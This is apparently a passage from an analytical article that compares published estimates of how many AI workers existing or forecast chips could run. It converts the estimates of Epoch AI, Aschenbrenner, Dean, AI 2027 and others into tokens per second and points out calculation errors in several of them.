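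Overall AI progress also speeds up less than algorithmic progress does. In the story, about half of normal progress comes from using more computing power, which continues to grow at its usual rate, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster.

### Revisions since 2025

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since revised its views on timing. It never treated March 2027 as a firm prediction for the superhuman coder. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI when they published the scenario, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the project replaced its forecasts of dates and speed-ups with a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

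In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. They expected the period to start even later because they thought growth in training computation and research staff would slow.

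Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier after adding evidence on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers. The project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, puts superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act to delay it.

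If the first superhuman coder arrived later, the workforce would probably be larger, because the company would have more chips by then. Dean expects the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. If that continued until mid-2028, and the model and the 6% share stayed the same, the company could start with about 900,000 copies at 30 times human speed instead of 200,000. Slower growth in chips would reduce this number, while a smaller or more efficient model would increase it.

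## Estimates for chips already installed

An estimate based on the chips a company already has doesn't require a guess about how many it will own in 2027 or 2030. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, even though the chips were already installed. The largest source of uncertainty is how much text an AI has to process to match a day of human work.

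### Nineteen trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's daily output in two ways. One starts from the chips:

1. Reporting by The Information, a technology news site, suggests that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. About 44% of them, or 480,000, ran models for users.
2. At their full rated speed, 480,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP a day. They can do the less precise arithmetic that suits running a model at least twice as fast, but they achieve only 5% to 30% of that maximum. Epoch AI settles on about 10^25 FLOP a day.
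3. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, this gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method starts from usage. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that rate of growth, they would send 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumes 4,000 tokens per message, or 16 trillion a day, and adds a quarter for software developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the two methods has a median of 19 trillion.

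The usage method's estimate depends heavily on message length. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, much longer than most visible replies, so the figure probably includes hidden reasoning or text that the model reads. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, reports an average of about 6,000 tokens read and 800 written per request. At 800 tokens per message, the method would give only 4 trillion tokens a day.

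Epoch AI also compares its result with Google's token count, which was 980 trillion a month in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. But Epoch AI later wrote that Google's counts very likely include input tokens as well as the tokens its models generated. At eight input tokens for each generated token, the ratio Epoch AI assumed for Google in 2026, the models would have generated only about 3.5 trillion a day. The 19 trillion figure is therefore more plausible as a count of all the tokens GPT-5 processed than of the tokens it generated.

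The usage method also shows that the chips were already in use, so OpenAI could run the full 7 million digital workers only if it stopped answering ChatGPT users.

### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI assumes that a person thinks 240,000 tokens in a working day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives about 80 million workers, if each GPT-5 token is equal to one token of human thought.

The alternative uses tests by METR, which measures AI ability by how long the same tasks take people. Epoch AI takes the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically uses on a software task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, and multiplies by eight.

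| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI keeps both methods because the value of a token varies between tasks. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, so the METR tasks may be a poor guide to other kinds of work. Yet the published median of 7 million is almost exactly the geometric midpoint of the METR range. Giving the two methods equal weight would raise the estimate to about 25 million.

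Multiplying an hour's tokens by eight also assumes that a day-long project needs no more tokens than eight separate one-hour tasks. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that longer tasks probably need extra tokens for planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. After seeing data from real use, its author cut the central estimate for a working day from about 140 million tokens to about 10 million. Using 10 million would reduce Epoch AI's count to 1.9 million workers, although many of those tokens are earlier text that the model reuses with little computation.

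### Only the tasks GPT-5 could already do

Both conversions apply only to work that GPT-5 could complete. It could not have done many other tasks with any number of tokens. GPT-5 was cheap on the tasks it could do. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does, at $10 per million tokens. A company would have a strong reason to give GPT-5 the debugging even if it still needed the engineer for the rest of the job.

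Epoch AI expects its method to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more kinds of work. The estimate could then serve as a lower bound on AI's economic effect, because AI will also do things that no person can. But the estimate could also fall, because the tasks a model can do first are probably the ones that are easy for it. If harder tasks need ten times as many tokens per hour of human work, the same chips will support a tenth as many AI workers.

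The estimate also leaves out the speed of each copy, which is needed to calculate how many copies would run at once. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million per second, slightly more than the AI researchers in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* produce in September 2027. Those researchers run on a much larger model, so each of their tokens takes more computation and should be worth more.

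### The comparison with the human brain

Epoch AI's brain-based count is about 100,000 workers. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would do 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes the brain-based count as "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate, but the correct ratio is about 60.

The 500 probably comes from an earlier version of the calculation. Five hundred times 116,000 is 58 million, which matches the "tens of millions of digital workers" still mentioned in Epoch AI's abstract for the same article. The better figures to quote are the 7 million and its interval, which appear in the article itself.

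Even the ratio of 60 exaggerates the disagreement, because the brain calculation assumes thinking around the clock, while a digital worker works eight hours a day. If both work eight hours, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million. Using Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain instead of 10^15 would raise this to 3.5 million, half of Epoch AI's estimate. The two methods can give similar answers, depending on the estimate used for the brain's computing power.

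### What the newest chips could write

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated in more detail how much text chips can produce, but did not convert the result into a number of workers. The estimate covers the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips installed at the end of 2025, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumes that they fill 48,000 racks of 72 chips and that each rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

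| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | Total written by all the racks, per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The chips can do much of their arithmetic and memory fetching at the same time. While they fetch data to write replies for one group of users, they can do the arithmetic for reading another group's requests. The slower of the two jobs limits the overall speed.

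For an 8,000-token request, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, most of it for reading the input. Fetching the 500 gigabytes of parameters once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Fetching the stored record of each user's text adds about half a millisecond per user. At 870 users, the arithmetic and the fetching each take 1.3 seconds, and the rack writes 870,000 tokens in that time.

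Longer requests slow this down mainly because of attention. Reading an 8,000-token request takes about 1 millisecond, of which about 0.7 is spent passing the tokens through the active parameters and about 0.3 on attention. A 128,000-token request has 16 times as many tokens, so the first part takes 16 times as long. Attention takes 256 times as long, because each token is also compared with 16 times as much text. Reading the longer request therefore takes roughly 85 milliseconds, while the reply is still only 1,000 tokens.

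Epoch AI checked the theory against 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. After adjusting for this and for a short delay on every token, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a rack with 8,000-token requests from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. These measurements make the estimate better grounded than most in this field, although the fastest tests used much smaller systems than a full rack.

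The estimate of 500 million is probably too low for AI workers that return to the same long text many times. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the model has to read all 128,000 tokens each time. In practice, an operator can often keep the stored record of the text and skip most of the reading. The chips must still fetch that record from memory for every new token, so long texts would still lower the estimate from 20 billion, but by less.

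With 8,000-token requests, the Blackwell racks in the 2026 estimate read and write about 180 billion tokens per second in total, roughly 800 times the 220 million in the 2025 estimate for OpenAI. The number of chips explains part of the difference. Kimi K2.6 also needs only about 64 billion FLOP per token before attention, less than Epoch AI's lowest guess for GPT-5. Finally, the 2026 estimate assumes that every rack is always fully loaded, while the 2025 estimate allows for much more waste by assuming 5% to 30% efficiency.

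Customers already use much of this capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research group Exponential View that all AI providers process a total of about 5 billion tokens per second, including input tokens. The Blackwell chips could handle that if requests were short or medium in length. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they alone would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips would have difficulty supplying this if requests were 128,000 tokens long.

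Meta's token use also casts doubt on converting tokens to workers by thinking speed. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI estimates included about 1 million output tokens per person per day. By the thinking-speed method, each employee would have the help of four full-time digital workers.

### Two global estimates of about 7 million

Two informal estimates for the whole world are close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. *Compute as People*, a 2025 blog post, starts from about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. It uses METR's tests to equate $80 of spending on AI models with 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. Amazon's cloud service charged twice that for an hour on an H100, so one chip could do the work of two people. If all 4 million chips ran AI workers, they could do 8 million hours of human work every hour.

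The estimate depends heavily on the hourly price of an H100. Aschenbrenner's rental price works out at about $3 an hour instead of $12. At $3, the $6 charged for an hour's worth of human work would buy two hours of chip time, and the world's chips could replace only 2 million people. But the $6 includes the AI company's profit, so the work may take less chip time than this.

The other estimate, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, dates from March 2026 and uses different inputs:

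- The world has about 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. About 60% of them, or 3.6 million, run models.
- A group of eight chips writes up to 3,000 tokens per second, or 1,500 on average because operators need spare capacity for busy periods.
- Each digital employee writes 100 tokens per second, so eight chips support 15 of them. The cost of reading is close to zero because the operator stores earlier text.

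This gives 6.8 million digital employees. The post checks this against AI companies' revenue of about $90 billion a year, which would buy 5 to 9 million at the prices of leading models. It also estimates that the available electricity could power 15.4 million.

The revenue check prices an employee who works 160 hours a month, while the chip count gives the number of AI workers running at any moment. If the chips ran all month, they could do the work of about 30 million such employees, roughly four times as many as the revenue would pay for.

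Epoch AI's 7 million differs from the two global estimates in a similar way, because it counts eight-hour workers. Putting all three on that basis removes much of the agreement:

| Estimate | Chips running AI workers | Headline | Eight-hour workers | Workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI only | 480,000 | 7 million | 7 million | 15 |
| *Compute as People*, world | 4 million | 8 million | 24 million | 6 |
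| March 2026 post, world | 3.6 million | 6.8 million | 20 million | 6 |

OpenAI had about an eighth as many chips as either global estimate counts. But Epoch AI estimates that each chip can run more than twice as many workers as the global estimates do, so its total for OpenAI is more than an eighth of either global total.

The two global estimates agree, at about six workers per chip, but small changes to their inputs would make them disagree. The March 2026 figure depends on a rate of 100 tokens per second, which is how fast leading models write, not how many tokens their work requires. Epoch AI's METR rates are equivalent to 28 to 280 tokens per second during working hours, which would give 2.4 million to 24 million digital employees at once. *Compute as People* and Epoch AI also both rely on METR's software tasks, so if those tasks are unrepresentative, both estimates are wrong.

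The global estimates also don't show the growth that one of them, *Compute as People*, predicted. It expected the cost of running models to fall at least tenfold a year, so that chips could replace about 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The March 2026 estimate is only 0.7%, which it attributes to companies using efficiency gains to run more capable models instead of more copies of the old ones. It assumes no efficiency gain until 2028, when it expects models to surpass people and cheaper versions to spread, and it projects 1.4 billion digital employees by 2030.

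### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

By late 2026, Epoch AI's own estimates were much higher. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.1 million assumed that October. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing faster than its computing power.

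The newest population estimate covers hardware made from 2025 to 2027, including some that companies have not yet installed. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. They convert these shipments into a number of chips and multiply by how many agents each chip can run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

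Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the chips already installed could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, Li and Bye equate this to about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, equal to 8 billion full-time employees in hours worked.

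But hours are a crude measure of work. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. An agent that finishes a task in a tenth of the time counts the same as one that spends all day on a failed attempt. Li and Bye's estimate therefore shows how many sessions the chips can keep running, while Epoch AI's 2025 method tried to measure how much human work the output would replace.

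It is also unclear whether customers would pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current API prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Falling prices could close this gap without leaving chips idle. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. If prices fell at that rate for another five quarters, the same work from agents of today's ability would bring in about $110 billion to $220 billion a year.

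## Converting the estimates to the same units

Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers, Dean's 600,000 copies and Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers differ by a factor of up to about 170, but the token totals behind them differ by a factor of less than 1.3. Aschenbrenner's chips would produce about 280 million tokens per second before half of them are set aside for experiments. The research chips in Dean's forecast for late 2027 would produce about 260 million, and Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2025 come to about 220 million.

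Tokens per second is a useful common unit because it doesn't depend on what an author means by a worker. The conversion has five steps:

1. Find how many chips the author counts, in H100-equivalents, and what share of them runs AI workers.
2. Find how many tokens those chips write per second. If the author gives FLOP/s, divide by the FLOP needed per token. If the author gives copies, multiply them by the speed of each. Leave out tokens that the model only reads.
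3. Record the number of copies and their speed separately. The token total already includes both.
4. Divide the token total by one human token rate for all estimates. This gives human-equivalents that run day and night.
5. For a comparison with people who work eight hours a day, multiply by three.

Davidson's 10 tokens per second is a convenient common rate, between Epoch AI's 8.4 and the 13 in *AI 2027*. It is faster than people typically type or read. *Counting AGIs* cites averages of 52 words a minute for typing and 238 for reading, which are about 1.2 and 5.3 tokens per second. A different common rate would change every result by the same factor, so the ratios between them would stay the same.

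### The three headlines

Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour is 278 million per second. Half of that is 139 million, or 14 million human-equivalents at 10 tokens per second each. His headline estimate is about seven times higher because he counts 1.7 tokens per second as one person and rounds up.

Dean forecasts that in the last quarter of 2027, 600,000 copies will each write 430 tokens per second, for a total of 258 million tokens per second. At the common human rate of 10 tokens per second, that equals about 26 million human-equivalents. His headline figure is much lower because it counts copies, each of which writes 43 times as fast as the common human rate.

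Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million per second, or 22 million human-equivalents at 10 tokens per second each. Its headline figure is only 7 million, even though counting eight-hour workers instead of round-the-clock ones should triple the number. Dividing 19 trillion by 7 million gives 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, or 94 per second over eight hours. That rate is based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses to finish software tasks, and it is 56 times Aschenbrenner's rate.

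In the table, a dagger (†) marks an input that has to be derived from the other figures because the author didn't state it. Running costs and speed multiples use each author's own human token rate.

| Estimate | Date | Model assumed | Chips counted (H100-equivalents) | Compute share | Running cost per copy (FLOP/s) | Human token rate (per second) | Copies | Speed multiple | Tokens per second | Human-equivalents at 10 tokens per second |
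|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 2023 | 500 billion parameters | 3,000† | 100% | 10^13 | 10 | 300,000 | 1 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | Not given | 50 trillion parameters | 30 million† | 100% | 10^15 | 10 | 30 million | 1 | 300 million† | 30 million |
| *Counting AGIs*, ChatGPT use | 2024 | GPT-4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Several | Not given | Not given | 9 million | 900,000 |
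| Epoch AI, OpenAI | 2025 | GPT-5, 50 to 300 billion active parameters | 1.1 million | 44% | 5 × 10^13† | 94† | Not given | Not given | 220 million | 22 million |
| Amodei | About 2027 | "Powerful AI" | Not given | 100% | Not given | Not given | 2 to 9 million† | 10 to 100 | 67 to 300 million† | 6.7 to 30 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | Any, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 10 million† | 50% | $0.18 an hour | 1.7 | 17 million† | 5 | 139 million† | 14 million |
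| *AI 2027*, story | March 2027 | 10 trillion parameters | 7 million | 6% | 2.7 × 10^14† | 13 | 200,000 | 30 | 80 million† | 8 million |
| Dean's forecast | Late 2027 | 2 trillion parameters | 15 million | 6% | 5 × 10^13† | 13 | 600,000 | 32† | 258 million† | 26 million |
| Steinhardt | 2030 | About 10 trillion parameters† | 1.6 million† | 100% | 1.8 × 10^14† | 8.4 | 1.8 million | 5 | 75 million† | 7.5 million |
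| Karnofsky | About 2036 | Human-level, sized by the brain | 32 million† | 100% | 10^14 | None | 317 million† | 1 | No figure | No figure |

The chip counts for Davidson, Steinhardt and Karnofsky assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, so the real counts would be higher. Steinhardt's row also assumes a 2.4-month training run, and Karnofsky's assumes a one-year run.

The converted estimates for 2025 to 2030 range from about 7 million to 30 million human-equivalents. Much of the remaining spread comes from Amodei's vague figure of "millions".

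### Amodei's millions

Converting Amodei's "millions of instances" to tokens per second requires a writing speed. A footnote to his first essay gives a speed of one page in 20 seconds, or about 33 tokens per second. At that speed, 2 million copies would write 67 million tokens per second and 9 million would write 300 million. Matching the 220 to 280 million in the other three estimates would take between 6.6 and 8.4 million copies. The range covered by "millions" therefore includes the other estimates, although its low end is about a quarter of Aschenbrenner's total before halving.

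His range of 10 to 100 times human speed gives a wider spread. If a human thinks at 10 tokens per second, a copy at 10 times that speed writes 100 tokens per second. Fewer than 3 million such copies would match the other estimates. At 100 times human speed, 2 million copies would write 2 billion tokens per second, about seven times as many as any of the other three.

*AI 2027* uses Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe what OpenBrain has in June 2027, when it runs 250,000 copies. If each copy writes 400 tokens per second, as in March, together they produce 100 million tokens per second, the same as 3 million copies at the writing speed in Amodei's estimate. OpenBrain's copies could therefore do a similar amount of thinking to Amodei's, with a twelfth as many copies.

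### What a token total leaves out

The estimates from Aschenbrenner, Dean and Epoch AI match closely, but this is largely a coincidence, because they use very different numbers of chips. Aschenbrenner uses all of his 10 million H100-equivalents to generate 280 million tokens per second, or 28 per chip. Dean's research chips generate about 260 per H100-equivalent, and OpenAI's about 460. The highest rate is about 16 times the lowest, so the three authors disagree about how AI works.

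The tokens also come from models of different sizes. Dean's late-2027 model takes as much computation to run as one with 2 trillion active parameters, so each token takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, or 7 to 40 times what Epoch AI assumes for a GPT-5 token. Larger models aren't always more capable, but Dean assumes that the 2027 model is a superintelligence, while GPT-5 could not do most people's jobs. Equal token totals therefore don't mean that the two groups of AI workers could get the same amount done.

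*Counting AGIs* tries to allow for this with a factor called capabilities per token. A value of 1 means that a model gets as much done per token as a person does. At 0.001, the model needs 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work, perhaps because it makes mistakes and has to correct them, and Epoch AI's 22 million human-equivalents would be worth 22,000 people. The paper says the factor could plausibly differ from 1 by a few orders of magnitude and will vary between kinds of work. However, its formula divides the population by the factor when it should multiply, which would make a weaker model's workforce larger.

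A token total can mean little by itself. Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and Epoch AI estimates that Google's models generate about 130 million of those. At the common rate, that is 13 million human-equivalents, almost the same number as Aschenbrenner's automated researchers. But many of Google's tokens are summaries of search results, and probably come from fairly small models.

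Epoch AI's row in the table also depends on whether its 220 million tokens per second include tokens read. If they include eight tokens read for each one written, the models write only about 24 million per second, and the 22 million human-equivalents fall to 2.4 million. Input length matters even more in Epoch AI's estimate for a larger set of chips, the Blackwell chips installed at the end of 2025. Depending on the length of the requests, these could write 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, or 50 million to 2 billion human-equivalents.

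### Estimates based on the brain

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post gives its estimate in copy-years and doesn't mention tokens, so converting it requires two extra assumptions. The first is how long the copies run. If they run for a year, there are 317 million of them, on chips that together do 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The second is how much computation the model needs per token. If it has 5 trillion parameters, those chips generate 3.2 billion tokens per second, and dividing by 10 tokens per second per person gives the same 317 million people. But the Chinchilla rule implies about 91 trillion parameters for a training run of 10^30 FLOP, which would reduce the output to 174 million tokens per second, or 17 million people. Karnofsky's estimate is more than ten times the others if the model is the smaller size, but falls among them if it is the larger. His post gives no reason to prefer either size,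 so the table leaves his last two columns empty.

His figure is safer to compare with another one based on the brain. *Counting AGIs* includes such a calculation and says that Karnofsky's method looks the same as its own. The calculation starts from a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI thought possible before 2030, and assumes that it lasts 100 days. The chips then do 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough to run 23 million copies at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Karnofsky's inputs give 1.2 billion copies for a run of the same length, 50 times as many. His larger training run accounts for a factor of 5, and his lower estimate of the compute needed to run each copy accounts for a factor of 10.

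The study also offers two methods based on tokens, and with the same training run they give wildly different answers:

- If the cost of a token rises in proportion to training computation, as a fixed multiple taken from GPT-3, each token takes 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP. The chips write about 105,000 tokens per second, equal to roughly 10,000 people. The study calls this its least appealing method.
- If the cost of a token stays flat, output grows as fast as training computation. The study estimates that ChatGPT wrote 9 million tokens per second in 2024, from 26 million daily users who each sent 15 queries and got 2,000 tokens per answer. A run about 9,500 times larger than GPT-4's would raise this to 86 billion, equal to 8.6 billion people.

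The second answer is about 800,000 times the first. The brain-based figure of 23 million and the 28 million that Davidson's scaling rule would give both lie between them. In the first method, the study misstates GPT-4's ratio of training computation to computation per token as about 60 billion, but its own inputs give 6 trillion. Anyone who reuses the printed ratio would get a population a hundred times too small.

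### Adjusting for the working day

If each human-equivalent running around the clock counts as three eight-hour workers, the totals at the common token rate are 42 million workers for Aschenbrenner's researchers, 77 million for Dean's and 66 million for OpenAI's GPT-5 copies. This adjustment matters when comparing an estimate with a human workforce, but not when comparing AI estimates with each other, because both sides run all day.

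*Counting AGIs* accepts the factor of three but rejects a further factor that Davidson suggested because AI workers never lose motivation. The first human-level systems may have odd failings, such as getting stuck in loops that a person wouldn't, and these could cancel the gain. Weekends would justify a slightly larger factor than three. Li and Bye get 4.2 by comparing a 168-hour week with a 40-hour one.

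Multiplying by three also assumes steady demand. Aschenbrenner and Dean both calculate how much the chips in their estimates could generate if they were always busy. Epoch AI's 19 trillion is a daily total based partly on actual use, so it already includes the hours when fewer people send messages.

### Mistakes that the conversion catches

Working through the steps in order prevents several common misreadings:

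- A reader may multiply by speed twice. *Counting AGIs* does this when it turns Aschenbrenner's 100 million into billions, although the same study later warns against adding speed after dividing by a human rate. If a billion workers shared his 139 million tokens per second, each would get about six words a minute.
- Copy-years can pass for a population if a reader drops "for about a year each" from Karnofsky's figure. Steinhardt's estimate makes this mistake easy, because his 1.8 million years of work happens to equal his number of copies.
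- Some copies are only parts of a worker. The 200,000 copies in *AI 2027* in March 2027 write as much text as 8 million people at the common rate, but do the coding work of only 1.5 million.
- The day-length factor is easy to apply twice. Epoch AI's 7 million already counts eight-hour workers, so tripling it to compare it with a human workforce would be wrong.
- A whole fleet isn't comparable with a small share of one. Dean's 600,000 copies use 6% of the leading company's chips, while Aschenbrenner's researchers use 50%.

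Dean's estimate converts to 26 million human-equivalents and Aschenbrenner's to 14 million, but the gap widens when both assume the same share of chips goes to research. If Dean's company gave half of its chips to research copies and all the chips worked equally well, it would have about 5 million copies producing 2.1 billion tokens per second. That equals 215 million human-equivalents, 15 times Aschenbrenner's figure. The chips outside the research share are less specialised and might produce only half as many tokens each, but the total would still be about 120 million.

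## Which inputs produce the spread

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 project for an AI safety course, comes closest to a controlled comparison of these estimates. It starts from one forecast of training runs, made with Epoch AI's published code, and calculates the population in several ways. For 2030, the forecast is a run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, about 9,000 times GPT-4's. If that run lasts 100 days, the chips deliver 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The resulting populations range from about 8,000 to 6.1 billion, mostly because the methods use different figures for the compute needed to run one worker.

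| Assumption about running cost | Cost in 2030 | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute | 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP per token | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| A worker needs as much computation as a human brain | 10^15 FLOP/s per worker | 22 million |
| A chip writes a hundredth as many tokens as it does with GPT-4 | 2.6 tokens per second per H100 | 20 to 225 million |
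| Cost per token stays at today's level | About 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token | 6.1 billion |

The ranges in the last column come from using two different human token rates. The low ends are based on 13.3 tokens per second, and the high ends on typing speed, about 1.2 tokens per second. The 6.1 billion estimate is based on the faster rate and would be 70 billion at typing speed.

### Why the methods diverge

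The lowest estimates assume a fixed ratio between a model's training compute and the compute needed to run it for one token. For GPT-3, that ratio was about 900 billion. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running, so keeping the ratio means the 2030 model learns from 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. To use all its training compute, it would need about 110 quadrillion parameters, 2,700 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The higher compute per token uses up all the extra chips, so the number of workers is the same for a training run of any size.

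The choice of starting model also matters a great deal. Using GPT-4's ratio instead of GPT-3's raises the lowest figure from 8,000 to 52,000, or to 518,000 if only a tenth of GPT-4's parameters are active for each token, as the study suggests.

The flat-cost method, which scales up ChatGPT's output in 2024, makes the opposite mistake. For the 2030 chips to generate enough text for 6.1 billion human-equivalents, the model could have at most about 135 billion active parameters. That size is plausible and falls within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. But using 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP to train a model of that size would take more than 200 quadrillion tokens, thousands of times as much text as a large public copy of the web. A company could avoid needing that much text by training a much larger model and then distilling it, which means training a small model to imitate the large one. Dean expects distillation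 to shrink models quickly in 2027, but nobody knows how much it can shrink a model before the model loses ability.

The highest figure in the table is about 780,000 times the lowest. Growth in training compute since GPT-4 accounts for a factor of 9,000, because the flat-cost method converts all of that growth into more workers, while the fixed-ratio method converts it all into more compute per token. The remaining factor of 87 comes from the starting points, because ChatGPT wrote 87 times as many tokens in 2024 as the fixed-ratio method allows for any model.

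The other two methods avoid both extremes. The brain method takes its figure of 10^15 FLOP/s from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy and needs no assumption about tokens or model size. Its 2030 estimate is close to the 21 million that the Chinchilla rule gives at 13.3 tokens per second, but this is a coincidence of the year chosen. The number of workers grows in proportion to training compute under the brain method, but with the square root of training compute under the Chinchilla rule. For the study's 2027 training run, the brain method gives 449,000 workers and the Chinchilla rule gives 3 million.

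The chip method starts from an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 writes 256 tokens per second, allowing for time spent waiting for memory. The 2030 model has 100 times as many parameters, so each chip writes 2.56 tokens per second. A leading company with 102 million H100-equivalents would write 261 million tokens per second. The study also considers better memory on future chips, which might let them reach 50% of their theoretical speed instead of 15% and would raise the range to between 65 million and 750 million.

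Better algorithms could move the answer towards the flat-cost figure, but only if they reduce the computation needed to run a model. An algorithm that saves computation only in training brings human-level AI sooner without increasing the number of copies, according to the study. The study cites a guess by the writer Benjamin Todd that running a model will be ten times more efficient in 2030 than in 2024. A tenfold gain would raise the Chinchilla figure to about 200 million, still a thirtieth of 6.1 billion.

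The study also averages its results, which is less useful because the average combines contradictory assumptions and dates spread over a decade, so it doesn't describe any particular population. The study advises readers to pick a year instead. The mean of every estimate for every year is 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. The study then multiplies the 61 million by 24 to allow for round-the-clock work, four rival projects and an end to further training, which gives 1.5 billion. Some of the methods already include part of what the multipliers add. The chip method, for example, counts all of a company's chips, so doubling its estimate for the end of training counts some of them twice.

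### The adjustment for ability per token

The study's formula for ability per token is inverted, but its results change in the right direction. A model that needs ten times as many tokens as a person has a factor of 0.1, which reduces the chip method's estimate at reading speed from 49.5 million workers to 4.95 million. A factor of 0.001 reduces it to 49,500. The study presents its flat-cost results as using reading speed, but they start from 6.1 billion workers, a figure based on the faster rate of 13.3 tokens per second. At reading speed, they should start from about 15 billion.

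The adjustment reduces every method's result by the same proportion, so the ratios between the results don't change. Even at 0.001, the flat-cost method gives 6 million workers, far more than the fixed-ratio method gives with no adjustment.

### How many tokens make one worker

Changing the ability factor has the same effect as changing the human token rate. For example, multiplying the population by 0.1 gives the same result as making the human rate ten times higher. The human rates in use already vary widely. The table shows how many human-equivalents each rate gives for the same output of 100 million tokens per second.

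| Tokens per second | What the rate describes | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Typing | 86 million |
| 1.7 | Internal monologue, Aschenbrenner | 60 million |
| 5.3 | Reading | 19 million |
| 8.4 | Thinking, Epoch AI and Steinhardt | 12 million |
| 10 | Writing, thinking and speaking, Davidson | 10 million |
| 13.3 | Thinking, *AI 2027* | 7.5 million |
| 28 | Model's tokens per second of human work, low end of METR tasks | 3.6 million |
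| 278 | The same, high end | 360,000 |

The rates up to 13.3 measure how fast people produce or take in words in different activities, so nobody can show that one of them is correct. *Counting AGIs* calls Davidson's rate a reasonable overestimate of what one person writes, thinks and says.

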